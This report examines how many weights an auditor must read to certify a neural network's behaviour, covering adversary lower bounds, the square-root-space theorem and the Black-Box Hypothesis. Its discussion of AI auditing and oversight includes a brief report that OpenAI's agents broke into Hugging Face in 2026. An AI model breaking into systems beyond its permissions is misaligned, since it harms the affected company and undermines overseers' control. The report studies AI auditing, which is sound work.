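# How much of a neural network an auditor must inspect to certify its behaviour

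## The auditor, the network and what counts as inspection

An audit of a neural network is a check on what the network does, usually by someone other than its developer. The auditor might want to establish that a medical classifier never marks a certain kind of scan as healthy, or that a chatbot never gives instructions for making a nerve agent. The network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Large models have billions of weights, so the question is whether an auditor can certify a network's behaviour after inspecting only some of them.

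Computational complexity theory studies how much of a resource a task requires, and two of its branches are relevant here. Circuit complexity is the study of how many elementary computing steps a function needs. Property testing, which dates from the late 1990s, is the study of how well an algorithm can judge a large object, such as a graph with millions of edges, from a small sample of it. Researchers have rarely combined the two to study neural networks. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) said they knew of no earlier property-testing work on basic logical or arithmetic circuits, and proposed a model in which the algorithm looks up individual weights.

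### A network as a circuit

A circuit is a diagram of simple computing nodes, the gates, with wires between them. A feedforward network is a circuit whose signals run one way, from input to output, without loops; its gates are its neurons. Take one with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of them 0 or 1. A wire runs from every input to each of two hidden gates ("hidden" because they sit between input and output), and from each hidden gate to a single output gate. Every wire carries a weight between −1 and 1. A gate multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its wire and adds up the products. The hidden gates then apply a function with the name ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into 0. The output gate gives 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are these:

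- h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)
- output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0, otherwise 0

The gate h₁ gives 1 on (0, 0, 1) and 0 on the other seven inputs. But h₂ also gives 1 on (0, 0, 1), so the two cancel and the output is 0. On every other input, h₁ contributes nothing and h₂ can only lower the sum, so the network never outputs 1.

Now suppose one weight, on the wire from x₃ to h₂, drops from 1 to 0.5. On (0, 0, 1), the final sum becomes 1 − 0.5, and the output flips to 1. The output stays the same on the other seven inputs.

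The size of a circuit is the number of its gates, here three (two hidden, one output), or, where stated, the number of its weights, here eight. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, here two wires. The fan-in of a gate is the number of wires entering it, here three for each hidden gate and two for the output gate. The two measures of size can differ greatly, so a bound on the number of gates can still leave an auditor many weights to read. With n inputs and m hidden gates, this kind of network has m + 1 gates and mn + m weights, so a thousand inputs and a thousand hidden gates give 1,001 gates and just over a million weights.

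The circuit complexity of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, and a particular network that computes the function can be larger. For example, the original three-gate network above computes the same function as one gate with all its weights at 0, and the altered network computes the same function as one gate with the weights −1, −1 and 1. A large trained network may likewise be far bigger than its function requires.

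### Claims about behaviour

A behavioural property depends only on the function a network computes, not on its wiring. "Never outputs 1" is a behavioural property, but "contains a detector for (0, 0, 1)" is not, because the one-gate circuit that always outputs 0 computes the same function as the original network and has no such detector. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with feedback loops and a simple feedforward chain whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. The two differ in how tightly their parts depend on one another, but any statement about input and output at that delay is true of both or of neither.

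Much of what auditors want to check reduces to whether a network never outputs 1. Czumaj and Sohler note that two functions f and g agree everywhere exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is always 0. An auditor with a trusted reference network could therefore check another network against it by combining the two into a larger network and checking whether that network ever outputs 1.

The strength of a claim matters more than the property it concerns. An exact claim covers every input, and it is true of the original network but false of the altered one. An approximate claim allows exceptions on up to a δ-fraction of inputs, and with δ = 1/8 it is true of both. A claim can also come with a stated confidence, which describes the auditor's method. An auditor who samples at random may draw an unlucky sample, and the confidence is the probability that the method gives a correct verdict. Czumaj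 and Sohler require this probability to be at least two-thirds, as is customary in property testing. Repeating the test 51 times independently and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to below 1%.

Audits often combine a tolerance with a confidence level. Suppose a network breaks a rule on more than 1% of inputs. The chance that 299 random runs all come out clean is then less than 5%. An auditor who sees 299 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rule fails on at most 1% of inputs, whatever the size of the network.

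The meaning of "1% of inputs" does matter. Czumaj and Sohler count every string of zeros and ones equally. For a chatbot, almost every string of characters is gibberish, so a failure rate over all strings is almost useless for predicting failures on the prompts people type. An attacker will also search for the inputs that fail, however rare they are. Sampling realistic prompts helps only to the extent that the sample resembles later use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results are informative about behaviour outside the settings of the test.

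### What an auditor can do

A weight query reads one weight. An input query runs the network once on an input the auditor chooses and shows the auditor only the output. An intervention is a run in which the auditor replaces some internal values and observes what happens.

The policy literature makes similar distinctions under other names. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for access that allows only input queries, "white-box" for access to weights, internal activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code and documentation. They argue that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, partly because its results reflect how the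 system would behave in practice. These positions are compatible, because a run establishes how the system behaves on the input the auditor tried but, without further assumptions, establishes nothing about other inputs.

All of these moves can produce evidence that falls short of a certificate, which is a body of evidence that, once checked, guarantees the property at a stated level of certainty. He and colleagues define theirs as a rule for asserting a claim with error probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. A suspicious sign carries no such guarantee. For example, if an auditor forces h₂ to 0 in the original network and runs the input (0, 0, 1), the output becomes 1. This reveals a detector that a single gate suppresses, and the auditor would be right to worry about it, but the unmodified network never outputs 1.

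Finding no suspicious signs is also not enough to certify a network. An auditor who runs the altered network on seven of its eight inputs and leaves out (0, 0, 1) finds nothing wrong. Because one bad output refutes an exact claim, proving the claim requires an argument that covers all the inputs.

### Four costs

The resources an audit requires can mean the number of weights the auditor reads, the number of inputs the auditor runs, the computing time or the memory. An audit can need little of one and an impractical amount of another.

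This report distinguishes reading a network's weights from running the network. An auditor who sends a prompt to a chatbot through its public interface reads no weights, although the developer's machines use a great many of them to answer. An auditor who had to do the computation personally would have to read those weights. Czumaj and Sohler set aside results on how many training examples a network needs because, in their model, evaluating even one example means querying the whole network. This report counts an intervention as a run, although it requires access to the network's internals.

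Even after reading every weight of a network with one hidden layer, an auditor may need a great deal of computing time to determine whether it ever outputs 1. Without the ReLU this would be easy, because the two layers would collapse into one weight per input, and the auditor would only have to look for a positive one. Czumaj and Sohler prove that with the ReLU the problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that was fast on every such network would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which none has been found in decades. The obvious method, trying every combination of input values, takes eight runs for three inputs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

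The same gap appears when the auditor reads very little. If an auditor looks at q weights, at most q input bits can matter to the part of the network those weights make up, so a complete check of that part may take up to 2^q evaluations. For q = 40, that is about a trillion. Czumaj and Sohler point out, however, that the running time does not depend on the size of the network if q does not.

An auditor needs little memory to try every input in turn. A counter for the current input and room for a few running sums are enough, because the auditor can add each hidden gate's contribution to the total and then discard it. However, the auditor must look up the same weights again for every input. Storing every answer in a table would take 2ⁿ bits for a network with n binary inputs, or about 137 gigabytes when n is 40.

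### Why count the weights

Of these demands on the auditor, reading is the least obvious one to worry about. The largest language model in He and colleagues' experiments has 7.6 billion weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an ordinary computer can read that much within a minute or so. One reason to count reads anyway is that lower bounds on reading often need no unproved assumptions, while lower bounds on computing time nearly always do. The best known of these assumptions is that NP-hard problems cannot be solved efficiently. The number of reads is also a lower bound on computing time, because reading each weight takes time.

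The other reasons are practical, and the first is permission. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the model architecture stay off limits. This is the most extensive of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Excluding the architecture matters to anyone who hopes to certify a network by reading it, because the architecture specifies how the gates are connected. Czumaj and Sohler's testers, for instance, receive the numbers of inputs and hidden gates before their first query, and a reader can learn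 little from a weight without knowing which gates it connects.

An auditor's time is also limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, though they rated the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. The investigators were not reading weights, but an auditor who does faces a similar shortage of time. A machine can load every weight in a minute, but working out what any group of weights contributes to the network's behaviour takes far longer, so an auditor would like to do it for as few weights as possible.

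### The question, stated exactly

Fix a behavioural property, a tolerance δ and a level of confidence. The auditor knows the wiring and may look up any weight. A correct verdict accepts every network that has the property and rejects every network that breaks it on more than a δ-fraction of inputs; with δ = 0 this is the exact claim. Let q be the smallest number of weight queries with which some auditor can reach a correct verdict, at the required confidence, on every network under consideration. Leaving computing time aside, reading everything always suffices, so q never exceeds the total number of weights. The question is whether q is much smaller in either of these situations:

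- The network has size s, in weights. Does q grow more slowly than s, or even stop growing?
- The network may be of any size, but the auditor knows that its function has circuit complexity at most s. Is there a bound on q that depends on s and not on the size of the network?

In the three-input example, an auditor who has read every weight except the one on the wire from x₃ to h₂ cannot tell the original network from the altered one, and so cannot certify the exact claim. Knowing that the function needs only one gate does not help, since that is true of both networks. This gives some reason for caution, but eight weights are a poor guide to eight billion, where a single weight may affect the output much less. For "never outputs 1", Czumaj and Sohler obtain a number of reads that does not depend on the network's size. They do this by sampling gates and by giving no guarantee about networks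 that violate the claim but would satisfy it if a small share of their weights were changed.

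## What a bound on circuit size limits and what it does not

In the three-input example, one unread weight prevented the auditor from certifying the network. The same problem arises in networks of any size, and a short argument shows how many weights the auditor must therefore read.

### Why an exact certificate needs every weight

Take a network with n inputs, m hidden gates and one output gate. Every weight from an input to a hidden gate is 1, and every weight from a hidden gate to the output gate (an output weight) is 0. Each hidden gate adds up the inputs and the output gate multiplies each sum by 0, so the network never outputs 1. To make the audit as easy as possible, suppose the auditor already knows that the first-layer weights are 1 and that each output weight is either 0 or 1, so only the output weights are in doubt.

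Now imagine an opponent, whom computer scientists call an adversary, who settles the output weights only as the auditor asks for them:

1. The auditor asks for output weights in any order, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. The opponent always answers 0.
2. The auditor stops before reading all m, so at least one output weight remains unread.
3. Everything the auditor has seen fits a network whose output weights are all 0. It also fits a network in which the unread weight is 1.
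4. The all-zero network never outputs 1. With the unread weight at 1, the network outputs 1 on every input that contains at least one 1. The auditor must give both networks the same verdict, and for one of them that verdict is wrong.

So the auditor has to read all m output weights. This holds even if somebody else chooses which weights to show the auditor, because any selection that omits an output weight fits both networks. An exact certificate made up of weights must therefore include all m.

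This is a known fact about decision trees. A decision tree reads the bits of a string one at a time and then gives an answer, and Arora and Barak (2006), in *Complexity Theory*, count how many bits it examines on a given string. Here the bits are the output weights, and the function to compute is OR, which is 1 if any of them is 1. The online note *complexity measures for boolean function* calls a function "evasive" if every decision tree for it must examine all the bits on some string, and proves by an adversary argument that OR is evasive. Buhrman and de Wolf's survey *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* describes a related measure, certificate complexity, which is the number of bits that must be revealed to prove the function's value. For OR, one bit is enough to prove that the value is 1, but proving that it is 0 takes all of them. An auditor who wants to show that a network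 never does something has to prove that the value is 0.

Tolerating some exceptions does not help the auditor. The network with one positive output weight breaks the rule on all but one of its 2ⁿ inputs, so even an auditor who accepts failures on 90% of inputs must still tell it apart from the all-zero network. The bound applies only to an auditor who reads the network without running it, since a single run on any input other than all zeros would expose the failure.

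### Reading at random

If an auditor chooses at random which weights to read, the opponent cannot predict which weight will go unread. This reduces the number of reads the auditor needs by at most half.

Suppose the auditor reads q output weights and must give the right verdict with probability at least two-thirds. The opponent picks one of the m output weights at random and sets it to 1. Until the auditor reads that weight, every weight it reads is 0, exactly as in the all-zero network. The auditor accepts the all-zero network with probability at least two-thirds, and whenever it would do so, it also accepts the altered network unless it reads the changed weight. The q reads miss that weight with probability 1 − q/m, so the auditor accepts the altered network with probability at least ⅔ × (1 − q/m). This must be at most one-third, so q must be at least m/2. If the verdict must be right 99%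 of the time, the same calculation requires reading about 99% of the output weights.

A randomized auditor needs far fewer reads if it may disregard networks that would have the property after a few weight changes. However, Czumaj and Sohler show that it still needs on the order of m reads if it must never reject a network that has the property.

### From the output weights to the whole network

So far the bound covers only the output weights, which are a small part of most networks. With a thousand inputs and a thousand hidden gates, they are 1,000 of the 1,001,000 weights. But the opponent can use the same strategy on the first layer, by setting every output weight to 1 and every first-layer weight to 0. The network again never outputs 1. If the weight from input i to any hidden gate were 1 instead, the network would output 1 whenever xᵢ is 1, which is on half of all inputs. The auditor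 now has to read all mn first-layer weights, a million in this example, and choosing weights at random again saves at most half.

If a correct auditor knows only that the network has s weights, the number of reads it needs, q, grows in proportion to s, both for the exact claim and for any tolerance below one half. A bound on the network's size therefore limits q only because the auditor never has to read more than all s weights.

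These worst-case networks are rather odd because they sit exactly on the threshold, where changing one weight can change the output. Suppose instead that the first-layer weights are all 1 and the output weights are all −1. An auditor who has read half of the output weights can stop, because even if every unread weight were 1, the largest value the model allows, the final sum could not rise above 0. Half is still proportional to m, but the example shows that the bound depends on how close a network comes to breaking the rule. A network whose output depends on only a few known gates would also take little inspection to certify. The adversary argument rules out a method that certifies every network of a given size with little inspection, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network needs a lot.

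### A simple function inside a large network

The remaining question about q is whether a network is easier to check when its function has low circuit complexity. Even an enormous network may compute a simple function.

Knowing the circuit complexity did not distinguish the networks in the three-input example, because one gate was enough for either network's function. The same holds here for any m. The all-zero network's function needs only a gate with all its weights at 0. A network with one positive output weight outputs 1 whenever some input is 1, and a single gate with all its weights at 1 does the same. A network with one positive first-layer weight copies xᵢ, which takes a single gate with one nonzero weight. Knowing that the network's function has circuit complexity 1 would therefore rule out neither the harmless network nor the harmful ones. The number of reads would still grow with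 m, so no bound on q can depend on the circuit complexity alone.

If a developer hands over the one-gate version, the auditor can easily see that it never outputs 1. But the developer intends to deploy the large network, so the auditor must still establish that the two compute the same function. Here, that means establishing that the large network never outputs 1, which was the original task. A small circuit helps only when it comes with easier-to-check evidence that it matches the large one.

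### The square-root-space theorem

A recent theorem about circuit size may seem to promise more. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that a computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model that reads and writes symbols on several tapes, never needs more than about √(t log t) bits of memory, up to a constant factor. The best earlier bound, which John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant found in the 1970s, was t/log t. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound drops from about 50,000 bits to about 4,500. Williams writes that for decades most people seem to have believed such an improvement was impossible.

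As a corollary, an auditor can evaluate a circuit of s gates with bounded fan-in, on any one input, using √s bits of memory times a power of log s. Williams gets this by combining the theorem with a fast method for evaluating circuits on a Turing machine. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, works on the circuit directly and obtains a sharper bound of √(s log s) bits. For a circuit of a million gates, storing the output of every gate takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Shalunov's bound is about 560 bytes, again ignoring the constant factor.

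The number can be this small because the bound covers only working memory. The circuit and the input are kept in separate storage, which the algorithm can read any number of times but cannot write to. In a circuit of a million gates with fan-in two, each gate needs about 20 bits to identify each of its two sources and 4 bits to specify which of the 16 possible functions of two bits it computes. The description of the circuit therefore takes about 5.5 megabytes, roughly ten thousand times the working memory.

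### How evaluation becomes a tree

The method works by turning the circuit into a tree evaluation problem. In this problem, each leaf of a tree holds a string of b bits, and each node above the leaves computes a new string of b bits from the strings of its children. The task is to find the string at the root. In outline, Shalunov's construction for gates with two incoming wires goes as follows:

1. Substitute the chosen input into the circuit, so that every wire from an input carries a fixed 0 or 1. List the gates in an order in which each gate depends only on earlier ones.
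2. Cut the list into blocks of b/2 consecutive gates. There are about 2s/b blocks. The value of a block is the list of its gates' outputs.
3. A block has up to b incoming wires, and they may come from many different blocks. Insert relay gates, which pass a bit along unchanged, to gather these wires together step by step. Group the relay gates into blocks as well. Each block then takes its values from at most two others.
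4. Put the block containing the circuit's output at the root and trace its dependencies backwards. Wherever several later blocks need the same block, give each of them its own copy. The result is a tree about 2s/b levels high.

The copying makes the tree exponentially large, but the algorithm never writes it down. It computes nodes from the circuit as needed.

With a million gates and b at about 4,500, the tree has about 450 levels. Working down one branch at a time and keeping a block's value at every level, which is the obvious way to evaluate the tree, takes about two million bits, so it saves no memory. The saving comes from a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. For a tree of height h whose nodes have two children, it needs memory proportional to b + h log b instead of b × h. Since h is about 2s/b, setting b to √(s log s) makes the two terms roughly equal and gives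 the theorem's bound.

The procedure saves memory by doing its arithmetic in space that already holds something else. Suppose two memory registers hold leftover numbers x₁ and x₂ that the algorithm will need again later. The children of the current node have the values v₁ and v₂, and the node needs their product. The following identity holds whatever the leftovers are:

(x₁ + v₁)(x₂ + v₂) − (x₁ + v₁)x₂ − x₁(x₂ + v₂) + x₁x₂ = v₁v₂

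With leftovers 5 and 7 and values 2 and 3, for example, the left side is 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6. The algorithm can add v₁ to the register that holds x₁, use the sum, and then subtract v₁. The leftovers cancel, so the algorithm needs no fresh space for the children's values at each level. A real block computes something more complicated than a product, so Cook and Mertz represent it as a polynomial and use a longer sum in which the leftovers cancel in the same way.

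### What happens to reading and time

The algorithm has no room to store v₁, so it recomputes v₁ each time it adds or subtracts it. In the version Williams describes, evaluating a node once means evaluating each of its children twice for every term of the sum, and the sum has at least as many terms as the children have bits in total. For the circuit of a million gates, that is about 18,000 evaluations of each child of the root and about 320 million of each grandchild. Each evaluation reads the description of the circuit, so the theorem's algorithm reads many of the gates an astronomical number of times.

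A cleverer algorithm might repeat itself less, but in the worst case it would still have to read all s gates at least once, however little memory it used. In a chain of s gates, for example, each gate might pass on the 0 it receives from the one before. If the algorithm leaves one gate unread, that gate might instead turn a 0 into a 1, which would change the chain's output. This is the adversary argument again, now for a single input.

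The running time also gets worse. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, put the time of Williams's simulation at 2 to the power of a constant times √(T log T) for a computation of T steps. With T at a million and the constant at 1, that number has more than 1,300 digits. By contrast, an algorithm due to Nicholas Pippenger, which Shalunov sets out in an appendix, evaluates a circuit on one input in a number of steps proportional to s log² s, if there is room to store the intermediate values. Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, have since found a low-memory procedure whose running time is polynomial in the length of the tree evaluation problem. This is a real gain for tree evaluation, but a problem built from a circuit in this way has a length exponential in roughly √s, so the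 procedure would still take far too long to be practical here.

The memory bound may still fall. Shalunov (2026) points out that an algorithm for tree evaluation in logarithmic memory would reduce the bound for circuits to √s, and Henzinger and colleagues list whether such an algorithm exists as an open question. A lower memory bound would not reduce the number of gates an auditor must read.

For many neural networks, the theorem doesn't even save memory. A fully connected network with L layers of w gates each has about Lw² weights. It is ordinarily run one layer at a time, which requires storing only the values of the current layer and the next, or 2w numbers. The square root of the number of weights is w√L, which is at least 2w once there are four layers. With 100 layers of 10,000 gates, the ordinary method stores 20,000 numbers, while the square root is 100,000. The theorem is remarkable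 because it also covers circuits with arbitrary wiring, in which a late gate may need a value from near the beginning.

### From one input to all of them

An auditor who wants to know whether a circuit ever outputs 1 has to consider every input. Memory is still not the obstacle. For a circuit with n input bits and s gates, stepping through the inputs with a counter and evaluating each with the square-root method takes about n + √(s log s) bits of memory. Ben Daniel (2026), in the preprint *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, gives a bound for the harder task of counting exactly how many inputs make the circuit output 1. That bound is proportional to s/√(log s), which improves on the counter method only when n is close to s. For a thousand input bits and a million gates, ignoring constants, the counter method needs about 5,500 bits and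 Ben Daniel's bound is about 224,000.

The obstacle is still the time for 2ⁿ evaluations, and it is less clear than it recently seemed how much faster an auditor could go. Researchers have often argued that exponential time is unavoidable by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI has released a proof by its models that the hypothesis is false, and the scientists who proposed the hypothesis have joined the group examining the result. Ben Daniel's preprint already treats the hypothesis as refuted and borrows a technique from the refutations. Even if the refutations hold up, they would not by themselves provide a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems such as deciding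 whether a network ever outputs 1, but it would be unwise to rest a lower bound on an auditor's time on the hypothesis now.

The table sets out what each of these results bounds, for circuits of fan-in two except in the adversary's case.

| What one knows | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit at hand has s gates | Description length: about s log s bits. Reads: at most all of it | Whether fewer reads would do |
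| The function has circuit complexity s | Description length of the smallest equivalent circuit | The size of the network at hand, and the reads needed to check it |
| Pippenger's evaluation algorithm | Time for one input: about s log² s steps | Time for all inputs |
| The square-root theorem, in Shalunov's form | Memory for one input: about √(s log s) bits | Reads, which it multiplies, and time, which becomes exponential in about √s |
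| Ben Daniel's counting bound | Memory for all inputs together: about s/√(log s) bits | Reads |
| The adversary argument, for networks with one hidden layer | Reads, from below: every first-layer weight in the worst case, or half of them for a randomized auditor who is right two-thirds of the time | Reads for networks that are far from the threshold or have a helpful structure |

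## Whether reading a network tells more than running it

The adversary argument applies to an auditor who reads weights and never runs the network. One run can expose a failure that takes many reads to find, but reading can also expose a failure that takes many runs to find. For example, a single threshold gate, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold, can output 1 on exactly one input pattern. For the pattern (0, 0, 1), it checks whether −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ reaches 1. In general, each weight is 1 where the pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the threshold is the number of 1s.

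An auditor who only runs the gate, and sees nothing but 0s, has to try all 2ⁿ inputs to rule out an output of 1. An auditor who reads the weights can add up the positive ones and check whether the total reaches the threshold. For a gate with 100 inputs, that means reading 101 numbers instead of running the gate about 10³⁰ times.

Few people would need to audit a single gate, though. For circuits in general, nobody knows whether reading has any such advantage.

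### The Black-Box Hypothesis

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors, in a paper on making programs unreadable, conjectured that it has none. Researchers now call their conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. It concerns properties of Boolean functions, which give 0 or 1 for every string of n bits:

- If an efficient algorithm can decide a property from any circuit that computes the function, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it from input queries and an upper bound on the circuit's size.

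"Efficient" means that the algorithm may use randomness, errs with probability at most one-third, and runs in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of inputs and the circuit's size. The second algorithm receives the size bound so that both are allowed comparable running times. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) write in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that the algorithm can "see how large the box is" but cannot look inside.

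Some properties fit the hypothesis easily. Two runs are enough to tell whether a circuit gives the same output on the all-0 input as on the all-1 input, so reading the circuit adds little. The important test case is the property "never outputs 1". Deciding it only by running the circuit takes about 2ⁿ runs, so if the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can decide it by reading the circuit either.

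Reading a circuit can have a real advantage over querying it only if the function has low circuit complexity. If the smallest circuit for a function has exponentially many gates, an algorithm that reads the circuit needs exponential time. In that time, an algorithm with input queries can record all 2ⁿ outputs, build a crude circuit from them and run the reading algorithm on it. Any real advantage is therefore limited to simple functions, where an auditor might have hoped that a bound on circuit complexity would help.

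The hypothesis is a scaled-down version of a theorem about programs with no limit on time or memory. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no algorithm can decide, from a program's text, any property of its input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack (Chapman and Williams, 2021, *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*). Impagliazzo and colleagues mention two interpretations of this. One is that nobody can do anything with a program except run it. The other is that the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is the easiest such property to decide, so an algorithm for any other would also solve the halting problem.

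Rice's theorem is false for circuits, because a circuit has finitely many inputs and an algorithm can try them all. It is false even with "NP-hard" in place of "impossible", because whether a circuit outputs 1 on one particular input is a nontrivial property in Rice's sense, yet a single run decides it. Barak and his co-authors therefore counted a property as trivial if an algorithm can decide it efficiently by running the circuit, and conjectured that efficient algorithms that read the circuit can decide only trivial properties.

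A proof of the Black-Box Hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve without randomness, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. One problem in NP is circuit satisfiability, which asks whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could decide this by reading the circuit. No efficient algorithm can decide it only by running the circuit, so the hypothesis would be false. Chapman and Williams still described the hypothesis as a major open problem in 2021, and its link to P and NP makes a quick proof unlikely.

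The hypothesis could also be false. Barak and his co-authors refuted a narrower version, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They constructed a special family of circuits for which an efficient algorithm can learn something by reading a circuit's text that no efficient algorithm can learn by running it. But the narrower version only requires algorithms to be right about circuits from this family, so the result doesn't refute the original hypothesis.

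### What a counterexample would provide

If the hypothesis is false, auditors can efficiently decide some property by reading a network but not by running it. Impagliazzo and colleagues asked what else such a property would make possible. Their answer depends on a measure called sensitivity. A function's truth table lists its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. The sensitivity of a property at that function is the number of entries in the table that, when flipped alone, change whether the function has the property.

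The property "never outputs 1" has sensitivity 2ⁿ at the constant-0 function, because flipping any entry of the truth table destroys it. The property "same output on all 0s and all 1s" has sensitivity 2 at every function. If a property has sensitivity s at some function, deciding it correctly with probability two-thirds takes at least s/2 runs. The argument is the same as for reading weights at random, with truth-table entries in place of weights. Limiting the circuit's size does not reduce the required number of runs much, because a circuit needs only a few extra gates per input bit to flip its output on one chosen input.

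Impagliazzo and colleagues turn a sensitive property into a method for circuit satisfiability. Suppose somebody has an efficient algorithm that reads a circuit and decides whether it outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs. The method then works like this:

1. Choose a simple function at which the property is very sensitive. The function that copies x₁ outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs, and any flip upsets the balance, so the sensitivity is 2ⁿ.
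2. Take the circuit C whose satisfiability is in question. Assume for now that it outputs 1 on at most one input.
3. Build a combined circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of C and x₁ is 1.
4. If C never outputs 1, the combined circuit just copies x₁ and is balanced. If C outputs 1 on one input, the combined circuit differs from x₁ there and is unbalanced.
5. Run the assumed algorithm on the combined circuit. Its verdict reveals whether C ever outputs 1.

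In the three-input example, the altered network outputs 1 only on (0, 0, 1). When each network is combined with x₁, the altered one outputs 1 on five of the eight inputs and the original on four. A test for balance would therefore distinguish the harmless network from the harmful one, although balance has no obvious connection with harm.

In general, C may output 1 on many inputs. A technique that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986 deals with this by adding random conditions, for example, that a randomly chosen set of input bits must contain an even number of 1s. Each condition removes about half of the remaining inputs. The technique produces n circuits. If C is satisfiable, the probability is at least one-half that one or more of these circuits output 1 on exactly one input. If C never outputs 1, none of them does.

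The property may also be sensitive at only some entries of the truth table. Inverting a random set of input bits before they enter C addresses this by moving its single 1 to a random entry. If the sensitivity is s, that entry is sensitive with probability s/2ⁿ, so one attempt identifies a satisfiable circuit as satisfiable with probability at least ½ × s/2ⁿ. It never reports that an unsatisfiable circuit is satisfiable.

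The result is strongest for symmetric properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the function output 1. "Never outputs 1" and "outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs" are both symmetric. If some functions have such a property and others lack it, then for some k the verdict differs between functions with k − 1 and k 1s in their truth tables. If k is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, flipping any of the 1s in a function with k 1s changes the verdict. Otherwise, flipping any of the 0s in a function with k − 1 1s changes it. Either way, the sensitivity is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. A small circuit can compute such a function by reading its input as a binary number and checking whether it is less than the required number of 1s.

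Each attempt then succeeds with probability at least a quarter, so twenty attempts all fail less than 1% of the time. If an efficient algorithm could decide any nontrivial symmetric property by reading, circuits of polynomial size could therefore solve circuit satisfiability. These circuits form a family, one for each input length, because each length requires the right starting function and there is no general way to find it.

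The general theorem covers properties with much lower sensitivity, requiring only that the sensitivity be exponential in n, say 2^(n/2), at a function of subexponential circuit complexity ("subexponential" means 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n). For n = 100 and sensitivity 2⁵⁰, one attempt may succeed with probability only 2⁻⁵¹, and simply repeating it would take far too long. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore apply an amplification technique by Ramamohan Paturi and Pavel Pudlák. With it, circuits of subexponential size could decide satisfiability for circuits with n inputs and subexponentially many gates.

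In 2017 this was good evidence that nobody would find such a counterexample, because one would refute a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The evidence is weaker now that refutations of that hypothesis are under examination, but some remains. Rewriting a circuit of s gates as a 3-SAT problem takes about s variables, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily beat trying all 2ⁿ inputs when the circuit has many more gates than its n input bits.

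The theorem does not rule out other ways for the Black-Box Hypothesis to fail. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that any property that takes many runs to decide must be fairly sensitive at some function, but that function might have no small circuit. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is still false exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy. If they are right, an auditor who cannot tell by reading a circuit whether it ever outputs 1 should not expect reading to work much better than running for any other behavioural property of general circuits.

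Another of their results concerns checking a bound on circuit complexity, which an auditor might want to do before relying on the bound. The proof combines a circuit C with a random function h of a few additional inputs, complicated enough that no circuit of size t computes it. The combined circuit outputs 1 only when both C and h do. If C never outputs 1, neither does the combined circuit, and its circuit complexity is tiny. If C outputs 1 on some input, fixing that input leaves h, so the circuit complexity is above t. An efficient test for "circuit complexity at most t" would therefore also solve circuit satisfiability. Unless circuit satisfiability is easy, the auditor has to trust the bound or get evidence for it elsewhere.

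### Weaker readers and simpler circuits

Chapman and Williams generalized the hypothesis by varying both the kind of circuit and the kind of algorithm that reads it. They proved several versions outright. In one, the reader is itself a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates with unlimited fan-in. Given the description of an arbitrary circuit, such a reader cannot decide any behavioural property except those whose answer depends only on the number of inputs.

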